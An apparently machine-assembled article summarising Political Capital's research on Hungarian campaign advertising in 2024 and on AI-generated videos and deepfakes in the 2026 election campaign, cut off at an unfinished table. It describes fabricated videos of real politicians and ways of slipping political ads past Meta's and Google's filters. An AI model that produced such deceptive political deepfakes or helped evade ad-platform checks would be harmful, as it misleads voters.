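# Political Capital's research on AI-generated content in Hungarian election campaigns

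## The institute and its study of the 2024 campaigns

Political Capital is a policy research institute in Budapest that studies disinformation, foreign influence, extremism and elections. Before the European Parliament and local elections of 9 June 2024, it measured how much parties and their allies spent promoting attack videos on Facebook and YouTube. Around the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, it studied AI-generated content, meaning images, video, audio or text made wholly or partly with generative AI. The 2024 studies contain almost nothing about AI, but they provide a baseline by recording who paid for attacks on whom, and through which organisations, before AI-generated videos became a regular part of Hungarian campaigning.

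### The institute, its funders and its critics

Political Capital began work in 2001. In its *Introduction* (2016), it says it owes no allegiance to any government or political body and commits itself to parliamentary democracy, the market economy, human rights and Euro-Atlanticism, meaning close ties to the EU and NATO. It relies on outside funding for individual projects. Its page *Partners and donors* has 29 entries for past funders but gives no amounts. The funders include several departments of the European Commission, the European Parliament, NATO, the British embassy, foundations close to Germany's Liberals, Social Democrats and Greens, the American National Endowment for Democracy, and the financier George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

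To study the 2024 campaigns, the institute worked with Lakmusz, a fact-checking site, and Mertek Media Monitor, a media watchdog. The European Media and Information Fund paid for the project, which began in October 2023. Political Capital tracked spending and messages, Lakmusz checked claims in paid advertisements, and Mertek analysed videos and ran focus groups and a survey. The Lakmusz journalist Szilárd Teczár wrote in *In Hungary, sponsored disinformation ran rampant during the campaign for EU elections* that all three belong to the Hungarian Digital Media Observatory, an anti-disinformation hub. The European Commission co-funds the hub, and the news agency AFP is also a member.

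Foreign funding is a charged subject in Hungary, and Viktor Orbán's government used it against the institute. In February 2025 it appointed a commissioner, András László, to trace American development money in the country, and in early 2026 it published his findings. László called Political Capital left-wing and put its income from the Open Society Foundations between 2016 and 2023 at $685,123. He also wrote that it had helped produce articles meant to discredit the Hungarian government, with support from the Global Engagement Center, a US State Department unit that countered foreign propaganda. The two papers he cited for this concern the Paks II nuclear project and Russian influence operations around Budapest's metro trains, not campaign advertising. László placed Mertek and the publisher of Lakmusz in the same foreign-funded network.

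The institute gave its fullest account of its standpoint before these charges, in *Anchored in values, respecting facts*, which it wrote for its twentieth birthday in 2021. It claimed "independence from political parties, but not from values". It acknowledged that before 2010 it had done political advisory work alongside its public analysis, and that its attempts to balance the two were "not without fault", but it maintained that the analysis had kept its integrity. It was blunter about a government bill that invoked national sovereignty, which it called "Kremlin-style" in *The draft of the new regime defense law further erodes Hungary's sovereignty*. It said the bill's purpose was to silence any organisation that criticises the government.

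The institute lists Soros's foundations among its funders. This matters more for some figures in the 2024 study than for others. Total spending comes from archives that Meta and Google publish, so anyone can add up the same numbers. The institute itself decided which advertisements to call hostile, so a reader who distrusts its politics has more reason to question those classifications.

### The politics of spring 2024

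Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a fourth consecutive term in 2022 with a campaign that presented the vote as a choice between war and peace. It governed until it lost the April 2026 election. In early 2024 it faced what Hungarians call the clemency scandal, over President Katalin Novák's pardon of a man convicted as an accomplice in a child abuse case. Novák resigned, and so did Judit Varga, who had approved the pardon as justice minister and was due to lead the Fidesz list for the European Parliament.

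Varga's former husband, Péter Magyar, then entered politics. He had held senior positions in state-owned companies and could attack the government with an insider's knowledge. He drew tens of thousands of people to his rallies and, as leader of the Respect and Freedom Party (TISZA), challenged both Fidesz and the existing opposition. His main rival in the opposition was the Democratic Coalition (DK), the party of former prime minister Ferenc Gyurcsány, whom Fidesz had treated as its chief enemy for decades.

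Hungary held its European and local elections on the same day for the first time. Turnout reached a record 59.46%, according to *A magyar politikai vezetők 2024-es európai parlamenti Facebook-kampányának összehasonlító elemzése* (Burai, Bagi and Juhász, 2026), a comparison of leading candidates' Facebook campaigns. In the European vote, Fidesz took 44.82%, TISZA 29.6%, an alliance around DK 8.03%, and the far-right party Our Homeland 6.71%.

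Hungarian law set no limit on campaign spending for either election. Fidesz had help from proxy organisations, which are formally separate from a party but spread its messages. The largest was Megafon, which trains, coordinates and finances pro-government influencers and pays to promote their short videos on Facebook and YouTube. The source of its funding is unclear. Megafon has attributed €12 million to anonymous donors, but reports show that it also receives public money through various foundations. A second proxy, the Civil Union Forum (CÖF), has long run negative campaigns for Fidesz.

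### How the study worked

Political Capital published nine analyses between 29 February and 21 June 2024, roughly one every two weeks. The project's summary report, *Fidesz & Co. flooded social media with anti-Western hostile disinformation* (2024), combines their results. The analyses use two sets of data.

The first covers total spending. The institute used weekly reports from the Meta Ad Library and the Google Ads Transparency Center, which are public archives of political ads on the two companies' platforms. It grouped the advertisers by party affiliation and added up what they spent from 31 December 2023 to 15 June 2024.

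The second covers content, and only on Facebook. The institute downloaded individual advertisements that ran between 4 February and 15 June and sorted them by message. It was looking for what it calls hostile narratives, a category with three features:

- the deliberate distortion of facts through manipulative storytelling
- the exaggeration of existing fears and threats
- the portrayal of opponents or other public figures as enemies

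Hostile narratives are a broader category than disinformation, because an advertisement can promote one without making any claim that a fact-checker could prove false. Lakmusz counted only the advertisements that repeated one of 46 claims it had checked and found false, misleading or out of context. It found 511, which cost at least €475,000. This is a minimum, because Lakmusz could not count advertisements whose claims it had not examined. Still, the sum is about a fifth of what the institute recorded for hostile narratives, so much of the institute's total depends on how one judges tone and framing.

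### Who spent the money

Between the start of the year and 15 June, the Fidesz camp spent €5.4 million on Meta and Google advertising. Fidesz and its politicians spent €2.8 million of this, Megafon almost €2.2 million and CÖF €0.4 million. The opposition camp, which consisted of 15 parties and their associated media, spent €1.4 million. Opposition proxies spent €121,000.

Most of this money came late. Political Capital's *Pro-government political advertisements are in record heights in Hungary* (2024) put the Fidesz camp's spending at almost €1 million up to 6 April. By 1 June it had reached €4.3 million, according to the institute's 8 June analysis, *Fidesz & Co. flood social media with anti-Western hostile disinformation* (2024). The opposition camp's spending also sped up at the end, from €839,000 on 1 June to €1.4 million two weeks later, although the institute counted 14 parties in the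 earlier figure and 15 in the later one.

These sums were large even by European standards. Fidesz was the biggest political advertiser on Google in the EU during those months, and it paid for the three most promoted videos, in a year when all 27 member states held European elections. Telex's *Three of the four most expensive political ad campaigns on YouTube* (2024) had already reported the pattern in April, when Google's archive listed more than 13,000 political video advertisements in the EU.

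The €5.4 million excludes pro-government media companies, which spent another €2.5 million promoting their content, some of it unrelated to politics, in the first five months of the year. Independent media spent €55,000.

Spending on hostile narratives on Facebook also came to €2.5 million, but the two figures measure different things. Fidesz and its allies paid for 98% of this total. Megafon alone spent €1.3 million, more than half. Fidesz itself and the pro-government media spent about €0.5 million each, and CÖF at least €76,000. Opposition parties and their proxies, mainly DK, spent €44,000. Political Capital also calculated that 47 cents of every euro of political advertising went to hostile narratives. It must have based that ratio on a total smaller than the €6.8 million the two camps spent on both platforms, since €2.5 million is only 37% of that amount.

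Fidesz left most of the attacks to others in its camp. The party paid for about half of the camp's advertising overall, but only about a fifth of the hostile material. Burai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they coded 509 Facebook posts by three leading candidates. Only 8% of the posts by Tamás Deutsch, who headed the Fidesz list, contained negative campaigning, compared with 26% for Magyar and 43% for DK's Klára Dobrev. The researchers attributed Deutsch's restraint partly to the party's media system, which could attack opponents for him.

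Their numbers also show a limit of the spending data. Opposition politicians often attacked their rivals in ordinary posts, which a study of paid advertising does not cover. Negative campaigning is a looser category than a hostile narrative, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. But the 98% is a share of the money spent, not of all the hostility in the campaign.

### What the attacks were about

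More than four fifths of the money went to two narratives. One portrayed European politicians and their Hungarian "servants" as warmongers who wanted a third world war, and the other was meant to discredit Magyar. Political Capital's totals for 1 June and 15 June show how the emphasis shifted as voting day approached.

| Hostile narrative on Facebook | Spending from 4 February to 1 June | Spending from 4 February to 15 June |
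|---|---|---|
| Pro-war politicians want a third world war | €684,000 | €1.1 million |
| Discrediting Péter Magyar | €928,000 | €1.0 million |
| Opponents serve foreign interests | €185,000 | €198,000 |
| The "unaccountable" left and the clemency scandal | €91,000 | €91,000 |
| Budapest's "incompetent" leadership | €82,000 | €85,000 |
| Other | €47,000 | €63,000 |
| Total | €2.0 million | €2.5 million |

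At the start of June, Magyar was still the leading target. In the last two weeks, the war narrative gained around €0.4 million and the campaign against Magyar roughly €0.1 million. The difference was partly because the two had begun to merge, with advertisers presenting Magyar as another pro-war politician.

Mertek studied the 105 Megafon videos with the largest advertising budgets, which together cost at least €518,000 to promote. Magyar was the subject of 39 of them, which accounted for 43% of the spending. In February the influencers described him as abusive and violent. In March and April they called him a "dollar leftist", a label for people supposedly paid by foreign backers. In May they used incidents from his campaign tour to portray him as aggressive again. Videos on the same subject came out within a day or two of each other and made the same argument, often with the same editing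 techniques, which suggests that the influencers were not working independently.

A small part of the €1.0 million spent against Magyar came from media close to DK, not from the government side. DK had been the strongest opposition party and stood to lose that place to TISZA. In *Disinformation blitz in the 2024 European election campaign*, Demény, Surányi and Krekó (2024) pointed to DK's campaign manager, who ran 125 advertisements in the 30 days from mid-April, 114 of them about Magyar.

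It is difficult to tell what any of this achieved. TISZA won almost 30% of the vote within months of Magyar's first appearance. He bought no Facebook advertising, and by the election his posts were drawing more reactions than Orbán's. That does not prove the attacks failed, because nobody knows how he would have done without them. In Mertek's survey, only 30% of respondents knew that Megafon's videos were paid content, and most found the videos disturbing and unreliable.

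A smaller campaign of the same kind in the local elections targeted Gergely Karácsony, the opposition mayor of Budapest. Alexandra Szentkirályi, the Fidesz candidate for mayor, and Megafon's influencers spent €85,000 accusing him of being corrupt, incompetent and pro-war, and calling him Gyurcsány's puppet. Szentkirályi withdrew two days before the vote. Political Capital called one of the campaign's videos, a cartoon showing Karácsony as the baby of the Gyurcsány family, a "qualitative leap" in the hostile portrayal of the mayor. The institute did not describe the cartoon as AI-made, although its invented scene ridiculing a real politician may resemble the AI-generated videos of the following campaign.

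### AI in the 2024 record

The deceptive technique that the 2024 studies do describe is an old one that needs no synthetic material. Editors cut real footage so that the speaker seemed to mean something else. The costliest example that Lakmusz documented used a clip in which Gyurcsány says that in war one must have weapons in one's hands. He was speaking about the opposition's political fight with Orbán, but 173 advertisements, costing €168,163, presented the clip as proof that he supported war in Ukraine. Another 38 advertisements claimed that Manfred Weber, the German leader of the European People's Party, wanted compulsory military service in every EU country, when he had spoken only about Germany.

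The 2024 reports mention AI as something one party, Our Homeland, campaigned against. The party built much of its message on the threat of a "digital dictatorship", in which bank cards and electronic records would allow total surveillance. One of its politicians, Dóra Dúró, warned that governments and corporations could use AI to control people's lives. Demény and colleagues treated this as an exaggeration of often legitimate concerns. Neither their study nor the project's summary report, which draws on all nine analyses, describes any AI-generated videos or deepfakes (footage or audio made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not).

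Nine days after the June elections, Lakmusz reported in *Even without a flood of deepfakes, disinformation still overshadowed this year's EP-elections* (2024) that the flood many observers had expected had not come. AI-generated disinformation had been prominent in the Slovak election campaign of autumn 2023 and around the Polish vote that followed, and fact-checkers across Europe had been preparing for more. The article was an account of the project's closing conference and covered the European elections as a whole, so it does not give a count of Hungarian cases.

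The study does not mention AI-generated content, but this does not show that the campaign had none. The institute classified advertisements by their message, and its definition of a hostile narrative did not consider how the images were made, so a video with an AI-generated background could have been classified without comment. The advertising data also excluded unpaid posts. The institute did study one kind of unpaid campaigning in 2024, identical comments that users post repeatedly under Facebook posts, but that research, *spread the word in the comments please*, dealt with text. The safest reading is that AI-generated content was not prominent enough in the paid campaign for any of the three partners to single it out, though it may well have existed to a limited extent.

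The Fidesz camp also had little reason to experiment. With €5.4 million for advertising and few obstacles from the platforms, it could show ordinary edited videos to almost anyone it liked. Those conditions ended when Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025. By July 2026, Political Capital described fictional AI-made videos as one way Fidesz-linked actors had tried to get around the platforms' filters, in *Miért vallhat kudarcot az államilag támogatott dezinformáció* (2026), a study of why state-backed disinformation can fail.

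## AI-generated campaign videos from October 2025 to February 2026

Political Capital published its main study of AI in Hungarian campaigning, *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó et al., 2026), two days before the April 2026 election. The study catalogued AI-generated videos that had circulated on Facebook since October 2025. The most watched came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a pro-Fidesz proxy that Bence Apáti started in early 2025 on Megafon's model. The watchdog Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely, which took part in the 2024 project, reports in its review of the Hungarian media, *Túlfeszített húr* (2026), that Megafon's owner bought the company behind NEM in October 2025 and that the company moved into Megafon's office.

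The use of AI-generated content was already well established when the catalogue begins. According to *Fidesz and AI*, by the news site Telex, the government side first used AI images in 2023, and their use rose sharply in spring 2025. Máté Kocsis, who led Fidesz's parliamentary group, posted a video of Magyar laughing as he cut through the fence on the Serbian border. In June 2025 a clip of Hungarian soldiers leaving for Ukraine and returning in coffins appeared on Viktor Orbán's social media. AFP reported that it also ran as a Facebook advertisement and on state television, in the last days of a postal vote on Ukraine's EU membership.

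### The catalogue

Demény and colleagues chose videos that carried a key political narrative and had either reached a significant number of users or caused intense public debate. They set no threshold for "significant". They then grouped the videos by message, much as the institute had done with the 2024 advertisements. The table follows their grouping, and its last column adds what Telex and Magyar said about labels.

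| Message | Video | Publisher and date | Plays | Disclosure of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Fidesz can keep Hungary out of war | A girl waits for her father, whose captors execute him | Fidesz Budapest, 18 February 2026; Fidesz, 19 February 2026 | 700,000; 818,000 | Not stated |
| Magyar serves Brussels and Ukraine | Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, presents TISZA's mobile app | Viktor Orbán, 11 October 2025 | 1.2 million | Not stated |
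| Magyar serves Brussels and Ukraine | Zelensky tracks the app's users | NEM, 6 November 2025 | 10 million | Not stated |
| Magyar serves Brussels and Ukraine | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, tells Magyar where to drive | NEM, 28 November 2025 | 9.2 million | Not stated |
| Magyar serves Brussels and Ukraine | Von der Leyen gives Magyar orders by phone | Viktor Orbán, 4 February 2026; NEM, a few hours later | 1.8 million; 3.7 million | In the text of Orbán's post |
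| TISZA's alleged domestic plans | A cartoon | NEM, 10 October 2025 | 28 million | Not stated |
| TISZA's alleged domestic plans | Magyar talks about pension cuts | Balázs Orbán, 28 October 2025 | 500,000 | None, according to Magyar |
| TISZA's alleged domestic plans | Magyar takes a young man away to the army | NEM, 31 October 2025 | 10 million | Not stated |
| TISZA's alleged domestic plans | A "TISZA Santa Claus" brings harmful gifts | NEM, before Christmas 2025 | 17 million | Not stated |
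| Magyar is mentally unfit | Magyar smashes a cardboard figure of Viktor Orbán | Fidesz parliamentary group, 13 October 2025 | 239,000 | None, according to Telex |
| Magyar is mentally unfit | Magyar mutters in a straitjacket | NEM, 17 October 2025 | 7.4 million | Not stated |
| Hungarians abroad should not vote | Six street interviews | Ellenszél, 4 to 7 February 2026 | 141,000 to 330,000 each | Not stated |

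The English edition misprints the date of the video of Zelensky tracking users as "November 613", and it links the car video to the Hungarian government's Facebook page without naming a publisher. The Hungarian edition, *AI-alapú manipuláció* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), published on 7 May, dates the tracking video to 6 November and names NEM as the publisher of the car video. NEM released the car video as part of the campaign for the national consultation, a government questionnaire sent to citizens. The link to the government's page supports the more general point that the consultation campaign had portrayed Magyar as von der Leyen's puppet.

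NEM's seven videos account for about 85 million of the roughly 92 million plays in the table. NEM paid to promote its videos despite Meta's advertising ban, so their play counts are a poor measure of their popularity. In October 2025 AFP described NEM's AI videos as mostly unlabelled.

Grouping the videos by message puts very different kinds together. The pension speech and the cardboard-figure footage are realistic fakes that their publishers presented as fact. The execution scene and Ellenszél's interviews are just as realistic, but the people and events in them are invented. The phone call, the cartoon and the Santa Claus video are openly fictional. Some others are harder to classify, such as the conscription video, which shows two real politicians in a scene that some viewers might take for real footage and others for satire.

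### Fakes presented as fact

In autumn 2025, Magyar took a life-sized cardboard figure of Viktor Orbán on stage at some of his rallies. Someone added an AI-generated sequence to a genuine recording of one of these rallies, showing Magyar smashing the figure in a frenzy. Balázs Németh, the spokesman of Fidesz's parliamentary group, played the video on his talk show, *Harcosok órája* (Warriors' Hour), after telling viewers that it was AI-generated.

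The parliamentary group then posted an excerpt from the show, commenting that Magyar's nerves were wearing thin. The post did not mention AI. Telex reported in *Fidesz's campaign levels up* that the group had edited the excerpt so that Németh and his guest, a journalist from the pro-government channel Hír TV, appeared to be discussing real footage.

The talk show used the AI-generated sequence as a joke with a warning, while the group's page used the same sequence as false evidence. The difference came from ordinary editing, the technique that had produced the misleading clips of 2024. The real rally and cardboard figure also made the fake more believable, because anyone who had followed Magyar's tour would have recognised the setting. The video had 239,000 recorded plays, the fewest of any of the pro-government videos. On 17 November, five weeks after the post, AFP's fact-checkers published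 their finding that the video was manipulated.

Balázs Orbán, political director and campaign chief to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán (no relation), posted the pension video two weeks after the cardboard one. In it, Magyar stands at a lectern and speaks about cutting pensions, using sentences originally said by other people. The English edition describes those people as associated with TISZA, but the Hungarian edition says they had at most a loose connection to the party. If the Hungarian wording is right, the video attributed views to Magyar for which his party had little responsibility.

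*Incident 1420* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, records Magyar's allegation that the video had no label. Magyar announced that he would file a criminal complaint against Balázs Orbán. Hungarian law specifically criminalises making false recordings that could damage someone's reputation, so the case might have shown how the law applies to a deepfake in a campaign. Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely, which finished editing its review on 30 June 2026, confirms that Magyar and the opposition politician Ákos Hadházy both filed complaints over AI-generated content. The review gives no outcome for either complaint, and there is no public record of one.

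The scholarly article *A politikai ellenségnarratívák dramaturgiája a generatív mesterséges intelligencia korában* (Szabó Palócz, 2026) compares the pension video with the fake phone calls in Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Szabó Palócz argues that such fakes matter less for their false claims than for the roles they assign. Each side quickly decides who is the victim, the aggressor and the rescuer, and the dispute moves from pensions to whether anyone can be trusted. This is a plausible account of the argument that followed the video, but Szabó Palócz did not measure how viewers reacted.

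Fidesz's own politicians, not NEM, published both of these fakes. In 2024 the party had left most of its hostile advertising to proxies, but a year later its parliamentary group and campaign chief were publishing the material that was easiest to prove false.

### Realistic scenes that never happened

The 33-second execution video does not claim to show a past event. In it, a girl waits for her father to come home from a war, and his captors kill him. The text Fidesz posted with it claimed that Magyar had made a deal with Manfred Weber, that Brussels was preparing to send troops, that Magyar could not refuse the EU, and that Hungarian soldiers would die in Ukraine under a TISZA government. Vialko reported in *Hungarian opposition condemns Fidesz campaign video showing soldier execution* that the video also included the warning that "Brussels is preparing to make it a reality". Magyar called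 the video "soulless manipulation".

The video is not a deepfake, because no real person appears in it. A fact-checker could examine the supposed deal with Weber, but the scene itself contains nothing to check. An AI label would make clear that no soldier had died on camera, but it would not address the suggestion that a soldier might soon die.

NEM's conscription video shows Magyar and Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, TISZA's defence expert and a former chief of the general staff, breaking into a young couple's home and taking the man away to be a soldier. In the straitjacket video, Magyar sits in a psychiatric isolation room and mutters incoherently. Demény and colleagues call it dehumanising, and it is the clearest example in the catalogue of a video meant to degrade someone, whether or not anybody believed it.

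An invented scene can also end up presented as fact if someone else broadcasts it without explanation. In September 2025 the state broadcaster's news programme showed part of a NEM video in which a fictional reporter interviews a fictional passer-by, who objects to a tax increase that TISZA was supposedly planning. According to Telex, the programme did not tell viewers that AI had generated the interview.

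### Openly fictional videos

The phone-call video is the best example of open fiction, because Viktor Orbán said that AI had made it. Von der Leyen calls Magyar on a red landline and tells him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. Rain and lightning make it look like a dark crime film. Magyar answers that the election has to be won first and everything will be possible afterwards, and a narrator concludes that he cannot say no to them. According to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*, Orbán wrote alongside the video that "for now, this is only the work of artificial intelligence", but that it could become reality after a bad decision on 12 April.

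The European Commission criticised the misleading use of AI and urged Orbán to avoid deception, according to the OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning* (2026). Magyar called Orbán a "petty fraudster", announced legal action and asked supporters to report the post to Meta. A few months earlier he had told AFP that AI was not a problem if its use was "clearly visible and obvious to everyone", and that anything else could count as election fraud. Few viewers can have thought the call was real, so Orbán's post seems to meet that standard.

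A clear label on the cardboard-figure video would have removed the deception, because the video falsely presented the event as real. The phone call video already had a disclosure, but critics still objected to its claim that Magyar takes orders from Brussels, which came across just as effectively when everyone knew the video was fiction. A labeling requirement would therefore deal with the first case but have almost no effect on the second.

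Many viewers may also not have seen the disclosure. Orbán put it in the text of his post, but two thirds of the plays came from NEM's page, and neither edition of the study reports whether NEM repeated it there.

The other openly fictional videos turned political accusations into simple stories. Zelensky advertises TISZA's app as "fast, smart" and promises that users' data is safe with him in Kyiv. Von der Leyen sits in the passenger seat and tells Magyar to drive towards war, Brussels and higher taxes. Santa Claus brings every generation of a family something harmful. NEM's cartoon was the most watched video in the catalogue, with 28 million plays, although it was among the least likely to be mistaken for real footage. Demény and colleagues attribute its reach to its new style and heavy advertising.

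### The court rulings on TISZA's alleged plans

Several of the videos relied on claims about what TISZA would do in government. Demény and colleagues write that a court later found the party's alleged plans to cut pensions, raise taxes and bring back conscription to be false. However, the rulings concerned only two documents that the news site Index had attributed to the party: a proposal to increase income tax and an economic programme of about 600 pages.

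Index defended its article on the income tax proposal as opinion, and a court accepted this in September 2025. The Budapest Court of Appeal overturned the decision in December and ordered a new procedure. In early 2026 the Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled against Index over both documents, according to Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims*. Index said it would appeal the ruling on the longer one. After the election and a final ruling, it published a correction admitting that the material had no connection to TISZA and that nobody could draw conclusions from it about the party's tax or economic plans. Daily News Hungary reported that Magyar complained Index had put the correction in small print at the bottom of the page.

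The courts did not deal with conscription in these cases. Lakmusz had investigated that claim separately, and its *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar's Trump moment* traced the supposed evidence to a manipulated video that Fidelitas, the youth organisation of Fidesz, had distributed.

AI may also have helped to write one of the documents, the 600-page programme. According to Magyar, the court found that some of its references did not exist and were AI hallucinations. Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely also counts the false programme among the campaign's AI products. If so, the government's camp used AI-generated video to illustrate a story that came partly from AI-generated text. The government also held a national consultation on the alleged tax plans, to which 1.6 million people replied. The court did not rule on either document until early 2026, too late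 to affect the autumn campaign. By then NEM had already released its cartoon, its conscription video and its Santa Claus.

### How Fidesz and the government defended the videos

AFP reported in October 2025 that the government's general position was that AI-generated content is acceptable if properly labelled. AFP found several realistic posts by Viktor Orbán and his allies without a clear label.

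Balázs Orbán's office gave a more specific answer when Telex asked about a different video, in which a TISZA activist sends people to the Fidesz stand. It sent a screenshot showing that he had labelled the video as AI-generated. The label existed, but Telex found that it was visible only in Facebook's mobile app. People using a web browser instead saw a note that the audio was "original", which on Facebook means only that it does not come from another video. Gergely Gulyás, the minister heading the Prime Minister's Office, used a more reliable method for a clip of Magyar raging at a computer. The words "AI-generated video" were part of the picture, so they appeared wherever people watched it.

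László Palkovics, the government's commissioner for AI, argued that "everyone can see" that such videos are artificial. Telex replied that the comments under the videos proved otherwise. But Palkovics had also called for a code of ethics and a law restricting political uses of AI before the election. He told AFP that it would be better not to try to influence voters with AI content, but that everyone had to decide for themselves.

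Another defence was that an invented scene can stand for something true. A video in a Facebook group that Viktor Orbán had founded showed Ukrainian soldiers dragging a man from his family and beating him to death. The Government Information Centre told Telex it was glad that someone had made the video. It said that a Hungarian man, József Sebestyén, had died during forced conscription in Ukraine and that Hungary had a duty to remember him. The centre did not address whether viewers could tell which details were invented.

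In summer 2025, Németh complained on his programme that AI-generated political videos were flooding the internet and would lead to chaos, but by October he was introducing one with a smile.

### Videos from the opposition side

According to Demény and colleagues, DK was the only significant opposition user of AI-generated videos. They base this on a series by Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to the party. In six very realistic videos, an interviewer asks Hungarians living abroad whether they will vote in the Hungarian election. They say they will, for Viktor Orbán or for Fidesz, and each conversation ends in mocking laughter.

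The series supported one of DK's main campaign promises, to take the vote away from Hungarians abroad. Like the pro-government videos, it showed invented people in realistic scenes and aimed to make viewers resent a group. But the most watched of the six videos had 330,000 plays, about a thirtieth as many as NEM's conscription video.

Lakmusz's *Circumventing Meta's ban with AI-generated campaign videos* pointed out that DK opposed AI-generated political content and wanted to regulate AI during campaigns to prevent the manipulation of voters. That concern also applies to Ellenszél's videos, which benefited DK, although a party can in principle follow existing rules while asking for stricter ones.

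Lakmusz also described an obscure Facebook page whose AI-generated videos supported a DK candidate and discredited the TISZA candidate in the same constituency. The DK candidate denied any involvement, and Lakmusz could not establish who ran the page.

Magyar had also used AI. AFP found an unlabelled fake photograph of him in combat uniform, which he had posted with a joking message about why he would not join forces with the rest of the opposition. The catalogue contains no videos by TISZA.

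### The limits of the catalogue

The catalogue includes only videos that spread widely or caused debate, so it cannot show how much AI-generated content each party produced. It would miss unsuccessful videos from any side, as well as successful ones that Demény and colleagues did not notice. NEM's advertising also made its videos more likely to be included. The catalogue is good evidence that Fidesz and its proxies produced the best-known AI-generated videos of the campaign, but not that Fidesz made, for example, 90% of all such videos.

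The study gives even less support for its claim about still images. Demény and colleagues write that AI-generated political images "played a dominant role" on the Facebook pages of government-controlled media. They don't give the number of images, the pages or the period, so nobody can check the claim or compare these pages with those of independent or opposition media. The study also lacks support for its statement that no other EU country had seen so many deepfakes from government actors. It describes cases from Germany, Ireland and Slovakia but does not count deepfakes in any country.

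The choice of Facebook leaves out at least one large body of material. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 20 March 2026) identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts that had posted hundreds of AI-generated videos to promote Orbán and discredit Magyar. Outside social media, NEM put up AI-made billboards against Magyar and published a comic book about him, *Én, a kétarcú* ("I, the two-faced"), which was partly made with AI, according to Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely. Ten days after the election, the comic was no longer available online or in shops.

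## Reach and effect in the 2026 election

NEM relied on paid promotion, so the size of its audience depended largely on how well Meta's advertising ban worked. There is reasonable evidence about the ban's effectiveness, but much less about whether the videos changed anyone's vote.

### The advertising ban

Political advertising on social media is legal in the EU, but the Regulation on the Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising, which took full effect on 10 October 2025, requires companies that carry it to follow detailed rules on disclosure and targeting. Meta said it could not comply and would rather give up political ads altogether, according to Lakmusz's *Fidesz spent crazy amounts of money on Facebook-ads* (2025). Meta stopped carrying them there on 6 October. Google had announced the same decision in November 2024 and completed its withdrawal on 22 September 2025. TikTok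 has refused political ads worldwide since 2019.

*The Houdini Ads*, a Political Capital brief (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025), explains that Meta and Google still have to decide which ads are political. If Meta fails to recognise a political ad, the ad runs. Google has filed some political ads under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles" and "Beauty and Personal Care".

Fidesz had the most to lose. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the "post-reality" and post-advertisement era* (2026) reports that Fidesz-affiliated actors spent €9.2 million on political ads on the two companies' platforms in the first nine months of 2025, 87% of the Hungarian total. TISZA spent roughly €130,000 on Meta's platforms in the same nine months. The Fidesz figure includes spending by government agencies and pro-government media, so it is not directly comparable with the €5.4 million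 for early 2024.

Hunyadi and colleagues found that the ban had led most of the big political advertisers to stop advertising or switch to much less political ads by December 2025. Nobody can calculate how far spending fell, because the ban also ended most of the data. According to Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025*, Google has published no usable spending figures since 22 September 2025 and Meta none since 27 September.

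### The ads that got through

In the first six weeks of 2026, Political Capital monitored 407 politicians and groups and found 457 political ads of every kind on Meta's platforms. The ads came from Fidesz, TISZA and DK, according to Lakmusz's *Russian disinformation campaigns against Hungarian opposition figures*. Advertisers clearly did not need AI to get past Meta, since Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) describes some fairly ordinary ads, such as three versions of Balázs Németh's video about a freeze on utility bills.

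Political Capital nevertheless concluded that AI-generated videos appeared to pass the filters more easily. Its best evidence comes from NEM, which launched 76 ads for eight AI-generated videos after 10 October 2025. By 4 December, Meta had removed 47 of them, on which NEM had spent at least €64,300. Ten of the 47 had run for less than an hour and 18 for at least a week. NEM ran 30 versions of the ad for one video, which differed only in their target audience, and Meta classified 21 of them as political but not the other nine. Meta removed none of the six ads for the video of von der Leyen and Magyar in a car.

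These figures show that Meta's review was slow and inconsistent. To show that AI was the reason for NEM's success, the institute would have to compare them with the removal rate for similar videos made without AI. Some of that success probably came from disguising political content. In NEM's cartoon, a fox warns animals living beside the river Tisza about a property tax, and no real politician appears. The government used the same method without a cartoon when it left von der Leyen's face off the Facebook version of a billboard. AI may have helped mainly by making such disguises cheap to produce.

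Google did worse than Meta when researchers reported ads directly. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár et al., 2026), a joint study by Political Capital and Alliance4Europe, describes 15 ads that closely matched material Meta had already taken down. Political Capital reported all 15 to Google, which removed none.

### "Not Our War"

The institute's most detailed case comes from the fifth constituency of Pest County, which covers five municipalities near Budapest and has about 76,000 voters. Bence Tuzson, the justice minister, had won it for Fidesz in 2022 with 46% of the vote and was standing again.

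On 20 December 2025, someone created a Facebook page called "Not Our War" (*Nem a mi háborúnk*). It described itself as a news and media site, but it published only short AI-generated videos in which Hungarian soldiers are killed or wounded, usually leaving a family behind. One cuts from a groom receiving his ring to the same man dying in a grenade explosion at the front. The videos did not mention any political party.

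The page had only 338 followers in February, so it depended on advertising. Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) counted 132 ads up to 20 February. Meta had removed 18 of them, all for violence and none for political content. The page had run 379 ads when it stopped advertising on 7 March, or 380 by Demény and colleagues' count.

Demény and colleagues write that these ads targeted a single constituency. Most did, but Lakmusz found that 39 of the first 132 had targeted the whole country. The institute compares the constituency's 76,000 voters with the 182,000 to 210,000 plays that each of four videos received. Some of those plays may have come from other parts of Hungary, and one person can account for several.

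Lakmusz also recorded how many users the ads had reached by 20 February, which is a better guide. The highest figure for any video was 77,000, close to the number of voters in the district. But these are Facebook accounts, and Meta infers where their owners live. The campaign probably reached a large part of the constituency, though the share of its voters who saw a video is unclear from these figures.

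Three more pages advertised AI-generated videos in the same five municipalities. The table uses the counts by Voltsichina and colleagues.

| Page | Ads | Period of advertising in 2026 | Content |
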